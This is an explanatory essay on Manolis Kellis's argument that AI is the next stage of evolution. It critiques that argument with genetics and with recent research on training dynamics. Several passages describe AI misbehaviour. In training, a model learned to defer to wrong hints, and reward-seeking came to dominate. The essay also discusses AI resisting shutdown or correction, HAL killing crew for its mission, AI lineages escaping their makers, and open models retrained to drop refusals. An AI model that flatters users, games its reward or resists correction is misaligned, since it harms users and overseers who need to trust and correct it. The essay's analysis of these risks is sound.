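# Manolis Kellis on AI as the next stage in the evolution of intelligence

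## Before 2023: the biology behind Kellis's view

Manolis Kellis is a computational biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who studies how DNA works and evolves. He argues that artificial intelligence (AI) continues a process that began with genes and went on through brains and human culture. He also argues that people, as its makers, should guide AI and live with it as partners. He explained this view most fully in 2023, but much of it draws on his earlier research and on interviews he gave in 2020.

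Kellis grew up in Greece and France, came to the United States in 1993 and earned all his degrees at MIT. Before he turned to biology, he worked on AI, robotics and programs that recognise images and sketches, partly at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center. His 2003 doctoral thesis used computers to compare the genomes of related species. He is now a professor of computer science and heads MIT's Computational Biology Group. He told MIT CSAIL (2020), the university's computer science and AI laboratory, that DNA is a programming language, and asked how anyone could do biology without computer science.

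### Genomes, selection and culture

A genome is all of an organism's DNA, the inherited instructions its cells use. DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical units, which biologists write as the letters A, C, G and T. The human genome has about 3.2 billion letters. It includes about 20,000 genes, stretches of DNA that specify proteins, the molecules that do most of a cell's work. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Manolis Kellis*, the first of several long interviews in 2020, Kellis said that any two people share 99.9% of their DNA, but that two siblings still differ at millions of places.

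Kellis tells his genomics students that people are descended from the first digital computer rather than its inventors. By "digital" he means that inheritance comes in separate units. A cell can copy a DNA letter exactly, whereas information stored as the concentration of a substance would degrade within a few generations. Kellis himself said the comparison covers little beyond DNA, since the brain and much of the cell's activity around the DNA are closer to analog.

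Natural selection is the spread of heritable traits whose carriers leave more descendants. Sickle-cell disease is one of Kellis's examples. A change in one gene deforms red blood cells and makes it harder for the malaria parasite to multiply in them. Inheriting the change from one parent protects people against malaria, but inheriting it from both makes them seriously ill. The disease is found in the same parts of Africa as malaria.

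Selection favours different traits as the environment changes. Kellis told MIT CSAIL about a common variant that makes fat cells store energy instead of burning it. He said it helped people while food was scarce and did harm only after the Second World War, with office jobs and plentiful food. He may be right, but he noted in the same interview that variants with modest effects can also become common by chance, so the variant's frequency today does not prove that it was once beneficial.

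Evolvability is how readily a system can produce useful heritable change without breaking down. The way cells find their genes is a good example. They use short patterns of DNA near each gene, whereas an old computer program jumps to a numbered address in memory. The patterns are about eight letters long, and proteins that fit a pattern attach to it and help switch the gene on. Kellis imagined a coffee marker in front of every gene the body needs to handle coffee. If a mutation adds another marker to a gene, the gene is also used in a new setting, while its protein stays the same.

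He overstated the point when he said that one could flip 20% of the letters in a genome and its owner would probably not notice. Genomes tolerate many errors, but the effect of an error depends heavily on where it falls. Flipping 20% of the letters at random would damage nearly every gene. His own group found that correcting a single letter in fat cells from people at risk of obesity restored the cells' ability to burn calories.

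Cultural evolution is change in ideas, skills and customs as people learn them from one another, alter them and pass them on. Kellis calls genetic inheritance vertical, because it runs from parent to child, and the spread of ideas horizontal. He said a child from ancient Egypt who grew up today would turn out perfectly normal, because the differences between us and the Egyptians are mostly learned. The long human childhood, during which the brain stays easy to shape, leaves time for learning. He contrasted humans with birds, which he said have no culture. Later that year he talked about birds that learn complicated songs, which is more accurate, though human culture stands out for how much it accumulates.

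### The doubled genome of yeast

Kellis's own research offers a clear case of evolution building on what already exists. In 2004 he published a study of baker's yeast in *Nature* with Bruce Birren and Eric Lander. About 100 million years ago, an ancestor of this yeast doubled its entire genome, going from eight chromosomes (the separate lengths of DNA in a cell) to sixteen, probably because a faulty cell division left both sets in one daughter cell. Geneticists can detect such an old doubling by lining up the yeast's genome with that of a relative whose line branched off before it happened. Each stretch of the relative's genome matches two stretches of the yeast's.

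Kellis said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that yeast quickly lost about 90% of the duplicate genes and kept about 10% in two copies. Many of those it kept have to do with processing sugar, adapting to the environment, or how fast the cell copies its DNA and builds proteins. He connected this with the rise of fruit-bearing plants at about the same time, which filled the landscape with sugar and allowed yeast with a messy, oversized genome to survive. The surviving sugar genes are consistent with that explanation, but a rough match of dates isn't enough to establish it.

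A spare copy makes new functions possible because a gene with a single copy is hard to change. Most mutations that alter its protein also damage the protein's existing function, and the carriers leave fewer descendants. With two copies, one can keep performing the old function while the other collects mutations with little harm. Usually the spare breaks and disappears, hence the 90%. Occasionally a mutation gives it a use first, and from then on selection preserves both copies. Kellis also described a gene that has picked up several tasks over time and performs none of them especially well. Once it has a duplicate, each copy can specialise. This adds no new function at first, but it removes the conflict between the tasks, so each copy can then improve.

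Kellis concluded that useful change often passes through a stage that is worse than what came before. If engineers had designed evolution, he said, "we would still be perfectly replicating bacteria". The history of yeast supports this, but it fits less well with his idea of a layer, a new capacity that evolution builds on top of older ones, which remain in place. Yeast later lost most of what the doubling added, and Kellis himself described the history of genomes as a loop in which a lineage gains complexity and then slims down.

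### Selection from the single letter to the ecosystem

In his second appearance on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Manolis Kellis explained how natural selection can shape an organism's smallest parts even though it acts on the organism as a whole. A single DNA letter, he said, matters through its effect on the control element or gene that contains it. Control elements jointly contribute to the function of a gene, genes to that of a cell, cells to that of a tissue or organ, and organs to that of an organism. He said selection also acts on species and entire ecosystems, and he used this to explain altruism, arguing that species whose members were nasty to each other did not survive.

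Up to the organism, the ladder is ordinary biology, as long as it doesn't imply that natural selection acts separately at every level. A liver cell leaves no descendants outside its body, so good livers evolve through selection among animals with better and worse ones.

Biologists have long disputed how far selection acts on whole groups or species. The standard objection is that a selfish individual in a generous group receives help without giving any and leaves more offspring, so selfishness spreads inside the group faster than selfish groups die out. Many biologists therefore explain altruism through kinship. Under a rule that William Hamilton published in 1964, a gene for helping can spread when *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the helper's reproductive loss, *b* is the recipient's reproductive gain, and *r* is how closely the two are related. Kellis drew on the same idea in that interview when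 he said that a liking for kin brings a large genetic advantage. Defenders of group selection reply that cooperative groups can outgrow selfish ones if groups differ enough and exchange few members. Some theorists hold that the two accounts are often mathematically equivalent.

Selection among species is harder to defend than selection among small groups, because species die out much more slowly than individuals do. Kellis's example of plants and people trading oxygen for carbon dioxide gives his view little support, because plants give off oxygen as a waste product and would do so even if nobody were there to breathe it. An evolutionary argument for cooperation between whole kinds of beings, such as people and machines, depends on selection among species, which is disputed.

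### The genome as books and as a score

Nearly every cell in a body carries the same DNA, yet a neuron and a liver cell are very different. To explain this, Kellis asked MIT CSAIL's listeners to imagine every profession receiving the same encyclopedia in 23 volumes, one for each pair of human chromosomes. Plumbers need the plumbing chapters and physicists the chapters on nuclear physics. The epigenome, the chemical marks on DNA and on the material that packs it, bookmarks the chapters each cell needs. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he compared the marks to the signs in an orchestral score that tell a musician to play softly or loudly. One such mark, a small chemical group on the DNA letter C, generally turns down the activity of a nearby gene.

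The comparison is right about the division of labour. Each type of cell uses a different few thousand of the 20,000 genes, and the marks help it keep its identity. The comparison has also guided research. Kellis co-led the Roadmap Epigenomics project, which mapped the marks in 111 types of cell and tissue. Using such maps, researchers found that the DNA variants linked to Alzheimer's disease pointed to immune cells, though they had expected the brain's neurons.

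The comparison with a musician reading a score fails because a musician exists before the score and apart from it, while DNA has no reader apart from the cell it helps to build. The proteins that recognise control patterns, and those that add and remove the marks, are products of genes in the same DNA. A genome never starts on its own, because a fertilised egg inherits a working cell along with its DNA.

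The genome also isn't divided into tidy chapters like a book. The fat-storing variant lies inside a gene called FTO, so researchers spent about a decade studying that gene. In 2015, Kellis's group concluded that the variant does not affect FTO but controls two other genes, IRX3 and IRX5, which lie about 600,000 and 1.2 million letters away. A gene's effect can also depend on the rest of the genome. For example, a gene version that did Neanderthals no harm contributes to disease in modern people. Comparing DNA to a programming language has limits too, because an ordinary program does not build the computer that runs it.

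### From chemistry to brains

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Kellis gave an account of the origin of life that already has the layered form of his later argument. Life needed a way to take in energy, a boundary between itself and its surroundings, and replication. Replication could happen without any molecule copying itself. If A helps make B, B helps make C, and C helps make more A, the loop reinforces itself, and any variation that speeds it up will spread.

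Kellis thinks RNA, a single-stranded relative of DNA, at first both stored information and drove reactions. In his account, RNA then gave rise to proteins, which can take on far more shapes, and RNA and proteins together produced DNA, which stores information more stably. Many biologists favour an RNA-first origin, but Kellis presented it as settled history, when it is a hypothesis about events that left no direct trace.

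Cells with a nucleus came later, followed by bodies of many cells and a nervous system to coordinate them. Kellis emphasized how much faster the brain responds than genes do. A cell takes from three minutes to half an hour to change which genes it uses, which is too slow for catching a ball, while the brain works in milliseconds. Genes build the brain but cannot control it from moment to moment. From this he concluded that life supersedes physics and the brain supersedes life. Taken literally, the claim about physics is wrong, because organisms obey physical law and maintain their order by using energy. The claim about the brain has some merit, since people can decide not to have children, which goes against the process that produced their brains.

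In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Manolis Kellis* episode on the meaning of life, released in late 2020, Kellis called life inevitable on every planet but said that human-like cognition perhaps was not. Dinosaurs had dominated for some 135 million years without it. Earth is the only planet known to have life, so his claim that life is inevitable is a guess. His doubt about cognition matters more for his view of AI, because if evolution could easily have failed to produce human-like cognition, it does not follow a law of progress toward intelligence.

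### Ideas, language and learning machines

That conversation comes closest to what he said in 2023. Kellis argued that the human brain is hardware that has hardly changed in 70,000 years, and that the explosion of knowledge since then came from better software, by which he meant language, education and culture. Printing and the internet sped up the exchange of ideas. For example, scientists published the coronavirus genome in January 2020 and had a working vaccine by the end of the year. He used the biologist Richard Dawkins's word "meme" for an idea that spreads from mind to mind, and added that memes also lead people to relocate. Students who love genomics come to Boston, meet, stay and raise children there, so genes and ideas evolve together.

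Some of this does not hold up. Kellis credited the flowering of ancient Greece to its language and said hieroglyphs could not express ideals such as justice. But earlier in the same interview he had mentioned Maat, the Egyptian goddess who personified truth and justice.

His ideas about language were more original. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he imagined linking two brains directly and suggested that a perfect transfer of thoughts might be worse than talking. A speaker compresses a large thought into a few words, the listener expands them into something slightly different, and that new version may be better than the original. He saw the same benefit in mutation. He returned to the subject on the podcast when discussing GPT-3, a large language model that OpenAI released in 2020. It is a learned model, meaning that its behaviour comes from numbers adjusted on data, not from hand-written rules.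 He suggested that copying those numbers into a larger successor would not transfer GPT-3's knowledge, and that the simplest way would be for GPT-3 to keep talking while the successor learned from its output. Engineers do train models on the output of other models, which they call distillation.

Kellis also drew on evolution to explain why learned models work. In his account, brains evolved to deal with one physical world, and artificial neural networks, loosely modelled on brains, do well on images from that world and badly on random noise. He praised deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, for tolerating error and for escaping solutions that are only locally best, as evolution does. Some of his examples were shaky. One was connections that skip layers, which engineers use mainly to keep the training signal from fading as it passes through a deep network.

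By the end of 2020, Kellis was describing AI as a relative of humanity. He said people share grunts, postures and emotions with apes, and a reasoning layer with machines that play chess and solve equations. He compared the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 with the step from apes to humans, since both kept the same architecture but had much more of it, and wondered whether general intelligence might need only "a ton more hardware". This is in tension with his own account of human history, in which people's hardware stayed the same and culture drove progress. If that account is a guide, what and whom a machine learns from should matter at least as much as its size.

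He also imagined an AI that becomes aware of the hardware it runs on and decides to design something better, and he said people might duplicate themselves in other versions through AI. He had therefore described the layers, the shared reasoning and the self-improving machine more than two years before the 2023 interview. He used the word "baggage" in 2020 too, though he meant the memories and feelings that give words their richness. He said little about how people should treat such a machine, or what they should do if its aims differed from theirs.

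## April 2023: AI as the next layer of evolution

Kellis brought these ideas together when he returned to the Lex Fridman Podcast on 21 April 2023 and argued that AI may be life's next layer. OpenAI had released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a large language model, less than five months earlier. The episode, *Evolution of Human Civilization and Superintelligent AI*, lasted about two and a half hours and also covered work, friendship and the fear of death.

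### From bacteria to ChatGPT

Kellis started from the claim that life on Earth has become better and better at processing information. Even a bacterium compares the amount of food around it now with the amount a few seconds ago, and keeps swimming the same way if the amount is rising. Later organisms evolved cells that respond to light, then eyes that form an image, and brains that combine the senses and plan. In his account, people process information better than anything else on the planet.

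This is true of the line that leads to people, but most living things are still single cells, and some lineages have evolved in the opposite direction. Fish that settled in dark caves lost their eyes, and a sea squirt breaks down most of its simple brain once it attaches itself to a rock. Brains use a lot of energy, so selection favours them only where better information is worth that energy. Kellis had made a similar point in 2020 with his example of the dinosaurs.

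Kellis then returned to an idea from his 2020 interviews, that evolution builds new layers on older ones. A human body, for example, still runs on the chemistry of single cells. He described the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, as the top and most recent layer, and said that AI so far has only a neocortex. He was right that evolution builds on what exists, but the brain didn't evolve simply by adding layers. Its supposedly older parts kept evolving alongside the neocortex, and birds can do some impressive reasoning without one.

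Kellis then made his point about evolvability, that evolution has become better at evolving. He said that genomes cope better with complex changes than genetic algorithms, which are programs that look for a solution by copying candidates, changing the copies at random and keeping the best. Learned models share this advantage with genomes, which helps his case. One wrong character can stop a hand-written program from running, but a small change to a learned model's numbers usually alters its behaviour only slightly. Training relies on this because it improves a model through a long series of small changes.

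The argument finally extends from people to machines, because people handle information so well that they can build technology to do it for them. One layer can therefore build the next. People used their intelligence to create programming languages, used those languages to create ChatGPT, and may use ChatGPT to create the software that comes after it. Kellis said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the next round of evolution might be "self-replicating AI", meaning AI that makes copies or successors of itself. He did not say when this might happen.

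He also thought AI had an advantage over every earlier layer. Most animals spend much of their time finding food and shelter, and people have reduced that work enough to do other things. AI needs neither, so in his view it exists wholly "in the cognitive space". But AI does have material needs. It runs on chips in large buildings that use a great deal of electricity, and it depends on people to build the chips and run the power stations.

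AI is also an odd layer. The neocortex evolved as part of an animal's body, and the animal's descendants inherit it. People make AI as something separate from themselves, and it depends on human writing and industry. If AI is a layer at all, it is a layer of culture, and Kellis's comments on culture are the stronger part of his argument.

### Culture as training data

Kellis said that each person is trained on a part of human culture, while ChatGPT is trained on all of it. A child learns one or two languages and the customs of one place, and later perhaps a trade or a science. A large language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text. A training program compares each prediction with what the writer wrote and adjusts the model's numbers to make the right piece a little more likely. The trained model can continue a legal contract or a love letter because its enormous collection of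 training text includes many examples of both.

In this comparison, AI is both a product of cultural evolution and a participant in it. People learn from the model and write more text, and later models learn from some of that text. Ideas have always spread this way, which Kellis calls horizontal, but until recently only human minds passed them on.

"All of it" is too strong, because developers collect digital text, and far more of that is in English than in most other languages. It also holds little of what a potter knows about clay. People learn differently, too. A thirteen-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, whereas large models train on trillions, but the teenager has also spent those years handling objects and dealing with other people. OpenAI further trained ChatGPT on people's ratings of its answers, so its behaviour also reflects the preferences of a fairly small group.

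Kellis said such models learn to separate context, knowledge and form. His example was science written as a haiku. A model that can do this keeps the scientific content and changes the form, even though it has probably never seen that particular poem. The idea resembles his account of genes, in which a new control marker puts an old protein to use in a new setting. In both cases, being able to change one part while keeping the others makes it easier to create something new.

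The haiku shows that a model can vary content and form independently in its writing, but not that it stores them separately. It probably does, though not cleanly. Researchers can sometimes find a direction in a model's internal numbers that tracks a single property of the text, which gives Kellis some support. But Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, warn that such a direction may rotate as training continues, so the same measurement would no longer track the same property.

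### What natural selection needs

"Evolution" can describe a history or name a mechanism. As a description, it means that something changed step by step, with later forms building on earlier ones. Cars don't reproduce, but they evolved in this sense from carriages with engines to today's cars.

Evolution by natural selection is a mechanism that operates in a population when its members vary, their offspring inherit some of the differences, and those differences affect how many offspring each member leaves. If all three conditions hold for the same trait, the trait becomes more or less common without anyone intending it. Kellis's account works well as a description, but it would also need this mechanism to predict where AI is heading.

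Suppose a company develops a family of AI models and chooses which versions to keep. The versions vary a lot because the developers try different sizes, data and training methods. Inheritance depends on how a new model is made. When developers adapt an existing model to a new purpose, the new version starts with an exact copy of the old one's parameters, so it inherits more exactly than most animals do. But the forum essay *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* points out that a company usually trains a large new model from scratch. The design, code, data and developers' experience still carry over, along with any text that older models wrote for the new one to learn from.

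A successful model runs on thousands of machines at once, but these copies are identical and leave no descendants of their own, so they are more like printed copies of a book than a population of animals. The differences that matter are between versions, and the developers decide which version becomes the starting point for the next.

This is artificial selection, which is how people bred wolves into dogs. It can meet all three conditions, and Charles Darwin used it to introduce natural selection. But developers have much more control than breeders. A breeder waits for a useful variant to turn up, while a developer who notices a fault can try to correct it in the next version, or drop the design and start again. Which models spread depends mainly on what developers and their customers want. They may want a model that is helpful and cheap to run, and a model doesn't have to care about its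 own survival to be selected for those traits.

*The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper on AI and natural selection, separates two arguments that people often confuse. One is that selection will produce selfish machines, as it produced selfish animals. The other is that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't reach the goal once it is off. An AI might resist shutdown for this second reason, so its resistance would not be good evidence that AI evolves by natural selection.

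### Selection during training

Something closer to natural selection happens while a single model is in training. In reinforcement learning, a model answers many questions, a program scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Soubki and colleagues, at the University of Cambridge, treated a model's possible answers as a population. They showed that any trait of those answers follows an equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe how traits change from one generation to the next:

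Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*) + E[*ω* Δ*s*]

Here *T* is the average level of the trait, *s* is how strongly one answer shows it, and *ω* is that answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The first term on the right, a covariance, is large when answers that show the trait also become more likely. The second term is the average change in the answers' own trait scores, weighted by *ω*. It is zero for any trait that one can judge from the answer alone, because a flattering answer is just as flattering whichever version of the model wrote it.

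For example, suppose half of a model's answers agree with the user. If a training step makes those answers 1.2 times as likely and the rest 0.8 times as likely, the covariance is 0.1, and agreement rises from 50% to 60%. Agreement rises whenever agreeing answers happen to score well, even if the scoring program never checks for it. Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking.

They tested it on a small language model trained to solve multiple-choice arithmetic problems. Each problem included a hint about what another person had suggested, and the model was rewarded only for correct answers. The researchers varied how often the hints were right, from 10% to 90% across several training runs, and then tested every model on 512 questions with wrong hints. The models trained on hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong one. Following a fairly reliable hint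 had often led to the right answer during training, so these models learned to defer even though deference itself was never rewarded. The equation closely predicted how fast this habit grew.

On 3 December 2026, Teun van der Weij and co-authors, including researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, published a related framework in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. The framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks. One of these is to work out what will earn a reward and do that, which can help on every task, whereas a trick for arithmetic helps only with arithmetic. In a toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can likewise start out very rare and still dominate by the end if training is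 diverse enough. Ecologists see a comparable pattern in animals, as changeable environments tend to favour generalists.

These results make the comparison with evolution more exact, but they don't show that training is natural selection. Price's equation holds for any shift in probabilities, whatever caused it, so the close match in the arithmetic test mainly shows that the researchers could measure the shift well. Answers also have no offspring, and training calculates which changes to the model's numbers should raise its score, whereas mutations arise regardless of whether they help.

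It isn't even clear what inside a model would be competing. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) began by treating circuits, the parts of a network that carry out particular computations, as units of selection. He came to think that this skips the hard part, defining what counts as a circuit.

Even so, hitchhiking makes artificial selection less reassuring. Developers choose which traits to reward, but they also get any traits that come along with them. Similarly, dog breeders selected for flat faces and got dogs that struggle to breathe.

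### AI that helps to build AI

Kellis's idea that one layer builds the next has held up well as a description. When he gave the interview, people did nearly all the work of building AI. By December 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies and doing a growing share of their research. In the podcast panel *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) and three researchers discussed how near AI is to a loop in which each system helps build a better one.

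Building a successor differs from reproducing, however. For natural selection to act on AI models, a successor has to resemble the particular model that built it, and the traits they share have to affect which models build successors of their own. People still decide which models to train and release, and they pay for the chips.

Inheritance becomes stronger when an older model writes training text for a newer one or grades its answers. The older model can then pass on its habits, including some that nobody chose. If a habit also made developers more likely to pick that model as a teacher, it could spread across generations without anyone intending it. Kellis's self-replicating AI would then be evolving in the biological sense, even though people still owned the machines.

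### How AI could enter evolution

The evolutionary biologists Rainey and Hochberg raised another possibility in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), that people and AI might come to depend on each other so deeply that selection acts on them as a unit. Rainey developed the idea alone in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026). Neither paper responds to Kellis by name, but they offer a stricter version of his layers.

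Their starting point is that evolution has several times produced a new kind of individual out of older ones. Genes joined into chromosomes, two microbes merged into the complex cell, and single cells formed bodies. Each time, the parts gave up much of their independence and came to reproduce together. Most innovations in a lineage never lead to this. Rainey's examples include duplicated genes, as well as tools and language, which changed how people evolve without becoming part of a new individual. By this standard, the doubled genome of yeast was an important change within one kind of organism, and ChatGPT could be just as important without starting a new stage of evolution.

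Rainey describes three ways AI could go further. The most familiar is AI that persists without reproducing. Its developers keep retraining it and retain whatever improves it, much as Jean-Baptiste Lamarck thought organisms pass on what they acquire during their lives. Today's language models broadly fit this description. They can change which people do well and have children, but the people are the ones evolving.

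Another possibility, and the closest match to Kellis's self-replicating AI, is AI that reproduces, varies and evolves in its own lineages. Such lineages might form partnerships with people, as some species do with each other. The partners' interests could diverge, and the partnership would then need a way to punish cheats or choose better partners. A lineage can also break away from its maker, as a few cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish have done. These cancers became contagious and now survive as separate lineages that spread from animal to animal.

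Rainey thinks the clearest route to a new individual is AI that children inherit. If a society gave every child an AI derived from the ones its parents used, including what those systems had learned, families would differ in their combination of people and AI. Children would inherit the combination, and some combinations would leave more descendants than others, so natural selection could act on the pair. This is a stronger reason to expect cooperation than Kellis's selection among species, because partners that can only reproduce together benefit from each other's success. Selection on the pair would also be very slow. A human generation takes about 25 years, so the arrangement would have to stay stable for centuries, and few AI products have lasted five years.

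Companies could reach this stage sooner. They compete, but they don't normally reproduce. If a company's routines and knowledge were stored in an AI system, its owners could copy that system into a new office and hire new staff, and the new company would resemble the original. Competition would then favour the combinations of business and AI that reproduced most reliably. Rainey expects that such companies would tend to keep employees who went along with the AI's decisions.

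All of this is speculative, as Rainey himself says. According to a press release about the 2025 article, carried by the science news service idw, the outcome will depend less on technology than on how societies, governments and institutions shape the relationship.

The merger of two microbes into the complex cell suggests that people might lose control if they merged with AI. One microbe gave rise to the nucleus, which holds most of the cell's DNA and controls its activity. The other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy, as people already do for AI, and has lost most of its own genes. Rainey argues that nothing in evolutionary theory ensures that the lineage that starts such a merger ends up in charge of it, and having made AI would not help people keep control.

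## April 2023: humans as creators, parents and partners of AI

Kellis was more hopeful than Rainey that the makers of AI can keep influencing what it becomes. In the 2023 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he called people "creators" who are still around to guide the next stage of evolution, and he hoped they would stay forever as AI's partners. Nothing guided earlier stages, such as the evolution of animals from single cells, whereas people can at least see what they are making and change it.

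He also compared AI to a growing child that may one day surpass its makers. He used the comparison more to advise people to treat AI as a child or partner instead of a tool than to predict how AI would behave. He doubted that AI could love anyone as a child does, and thought it might only fake love because it lacks the instincts behind it. He still considered deep friendships with AI likely, and imagined it as a mentor, coach or therapist who doesn't judge.

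These roles give people very different amounts of control. A creator can scrap a faulty product, but a parent has to raise the child they have, and a partner has to accept that the other partner can refuse.

### What stays human

Kellis thinks people are irreplaceable partly because of their baggage, the instincts and emotions left over from earlier stages of evolution. He associated this baggage with the limbic system, a loose group of brain structures beneath the neocortex that help produce emotion and memory. AI might work more efficiently without baggage, but he would not want people to lose theirs, because he thinks it contributes to creativity.

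Studies of people with brain injuries give Kellis some support. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described patients with damage to a region behind the forehead that connects emotion with decisions. They still did well on intelligence tests but made ruinous choices in their lives, and one spent almost half an hour trying to pick a date for an appointment. This suggests that human reasoning needs emotion, but not that all creative work does. AI systems have since found original mathematical proofs, apparently without any of the instincts Kellis had in mind.

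AI may also have more of this baggage than he allowed. Some of the people who wrote its training text were jealous, frightened or in love, and it learns how such people argue and plead. It can then flatter or threaten as they would, even though it may feel nothing.

Kellis also argued that people are bound to differ from one another, and genetics supports this. A parent passes on one chromosome from each of 23 pairs, which allows 2²³, or about 8.4 million, combinations. Two parents can therefore give a child about 70 trillion possible sets of chromosomes, even before counting the pieces that paired chromosomes swap. Each child then has to learn civilisation afresh, from different people. Kellis hoped that AI would take over mental work such as maths and leave people free to think in their own ways.

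AI could also make people's thinking more alike. In an experiment published in *Science Advances* in 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser had about 300 people write very short stories, some with ideas from a language model. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative on average, but those stories also resembled one another more, so as a group they had less of the variety that Kellis values.

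### Being replaced

Kellis was relaxed about becoming replaceable. He thought a digital twin, a program that answers as a particular person would, could give many more people access to that person's advice and leave that person free to do something new. He also expected AI to turn jobs into vocations. People would work fewer, more creative hours and have more time for art and other people.

That is easier to welcome on a professor's salary. A translator who loses her work to a program also loses her income, and whether she can then follow a vocation depends on who receives the money the program saves. Being unlike anyone else doesn't help her much, because her customers were paying for translations.

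Some writers think AI should eventually replace humanity. The roboticist Hans Moravec, who called robots our "mind children" in a 1988 book of that name, thought people should give them every advantage and bow out once they could no longer contribute. The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in a 2023 talk that succession to AI is inevitable and that people should prepare for it instead of resisting it. Kellis hoped that people would stay, although his talk of life's next layer can sound similar. The evolutionary account doesn't imply that people should leave, either, since evolution also produced the malaria parasite, which people try to get rid of. Even if people correctly forecast that AI would outcompete them, they would still have to decide whether to let it.

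### Alignment, obedience and rights

Alignment means making an AI system's aims and conduct fit what people intend or value. Kellis thought this was different from obedience. An obedient AI would help a poisoner who asked for advice, while an aligned one would refuse. He also suggested that an intelligent system may have to give up some consistency to be creative, so people shouldn't expect it to behave like a calculator.

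The conversation turned to the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the ship's computer, HAL, kills most of the crew to protect the mission, a goal that people gave it. Kellis concluded that people should choose an AI's objectives carefully and keep the ability to revise them.

Revising an AI's goals becomes harder once it is free to disobey. People benefit from its refusal when its values are better than its orders, but an AI with the wrong values may refuse correction just as firmly. Developers could let an AI decline a task but not deceive people or resist retraining, much as a conscientious objector refuses to fight but doesn't sabotage the army. An AI under those rules would have less freedom than a human partner. Kellis wanted AI to be a partner and also wanted people to be able to change its goals, which leaves open what should happen when the AI objects.

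Kellis thought that if AI came to have feelings or to suffer, people would have to consider giving it rights, even against their own interests. Emmett Shear, who runs the AI company Softmax, takes a similar view. He argued in The Cognitive Revolution's *Controlling Tools or Aligning Creatures* that steering a being that has no say in return amounts to slavery, though the same control is fine for a tool.

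Mustafa Suleyman, who heads AI at Microsoft, rejects this way of thinking. *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (Business Standard, October 2026) contrasted his view that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer with Anthropic's decision to ban sustained, needless cruelty toward its models. He later called protecting model welfare "very dangerous" (*Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake*, TechSpot, December 2026). He argues that models will be very hard to control if they learn in training that their welfare matters.

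Researchers could test that by training otherwise identical models with and without such statements and checking which ones resist being switched off. If the models trained with the statements resisted more, that would be a problem for Kellis, who wants AI both to have rights and to accept guidance. It would not show that models can't suffer, since an animal can be hard to control and still feel pain. Rights would also be hard to apply, because a company can run a million copies of one model and nobody knows whether they would count as one claimant or a million.

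### The call for a pause

A month before the interview, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Murray (2023) quoted its warning about an "out-of-control race" to build digital minds that not even their creators could understand, predict or reliably control. The letter therefore denied that AI's creators could guide it.

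Kellis opposed a pause because it could delay systems that were safer as well as more capable. He wanted developers to be open about their work, including by releasing models for others to experiment with. He thought rules should target particular harmful uses.

The letter asked only for a halt to the largest training runs, so researchers could have spent the six months studying the newly released GPT-4. Kellis's objection therefore depends on whether making AI safer requires building more powerful models. Sometimes it does, because larger models are often better at working out what a user means. But in 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained on human ratings to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

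Open release also makes it harder for creators to keep guiding what they have made. Once people have downloaded a model, its makers can't recall it, and a skilled user can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. But outsiders can study an open model and find faults that its makers missed.

More than 30,000 people signed the letter, according to the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023). No pause followed, so nobody knows what one would have achieved. In Semafor's *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, the letter's author said the main goal was to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down.

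### What children inherit

Parents and children care for each other partly because evolution favoured families that did. Human babies are helpless for years, so parents who ignored theirs left few descendants. Under Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping one's child can spread if the child gains more than twice what the parent loses, because the relatedness between parent and child is ½. A person and an AI share no genes, so their relatedness is zero and the rule gives no reason to expect either to help the other.

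Even close relatives have conflicting interests. In 1974 the biologist Robert Trivers pointed out that a mother is equally related to all her children, while each child is twice as closely related to itself as to a full sibling. Suppose extra milk benefits one child by *b* and harms its sibling by *c*. Selection favours a mother who stops feeding once *c* exceeds *b*, but it favours a child who keeps demanding milk until *c* exceeds 2*b*. Trivers used this to explain why young animals fight weaning. An AI that resembled a child in every way would still sometimes have goals its makers did not share.

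By Kellis's own account, AI lacks the evolved instincts that make children attach to their parents, so comparing AI to a child gives little reason to expect it to care about people. The comparison is a better argument about what people owe AI, because anyone who creates a being that can suffer has duties to it, even if they share no genes.

The best reply is that values can spread without genes. Adopted children learn their adoptive parents' language and often their morals, and Kellis had stressed how much people inherit through culture. Developers can also repeatedly reward considerate answers during training. David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher, is encouraged by the wisdom he thinks models have gained this way. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, he said his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe had fallen from 70-something per cent in 2022 to under 5%.

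De Kai, an AI researcher who has written a book about raising AI, says everyone has a part in raising it. Georgetown University quoted his advice to click on stories about other cultures and "like" respectful discussions, because AI learns from those choices. Users influence the programs that recommend posts and videos, but the companies decide the programs' goals.

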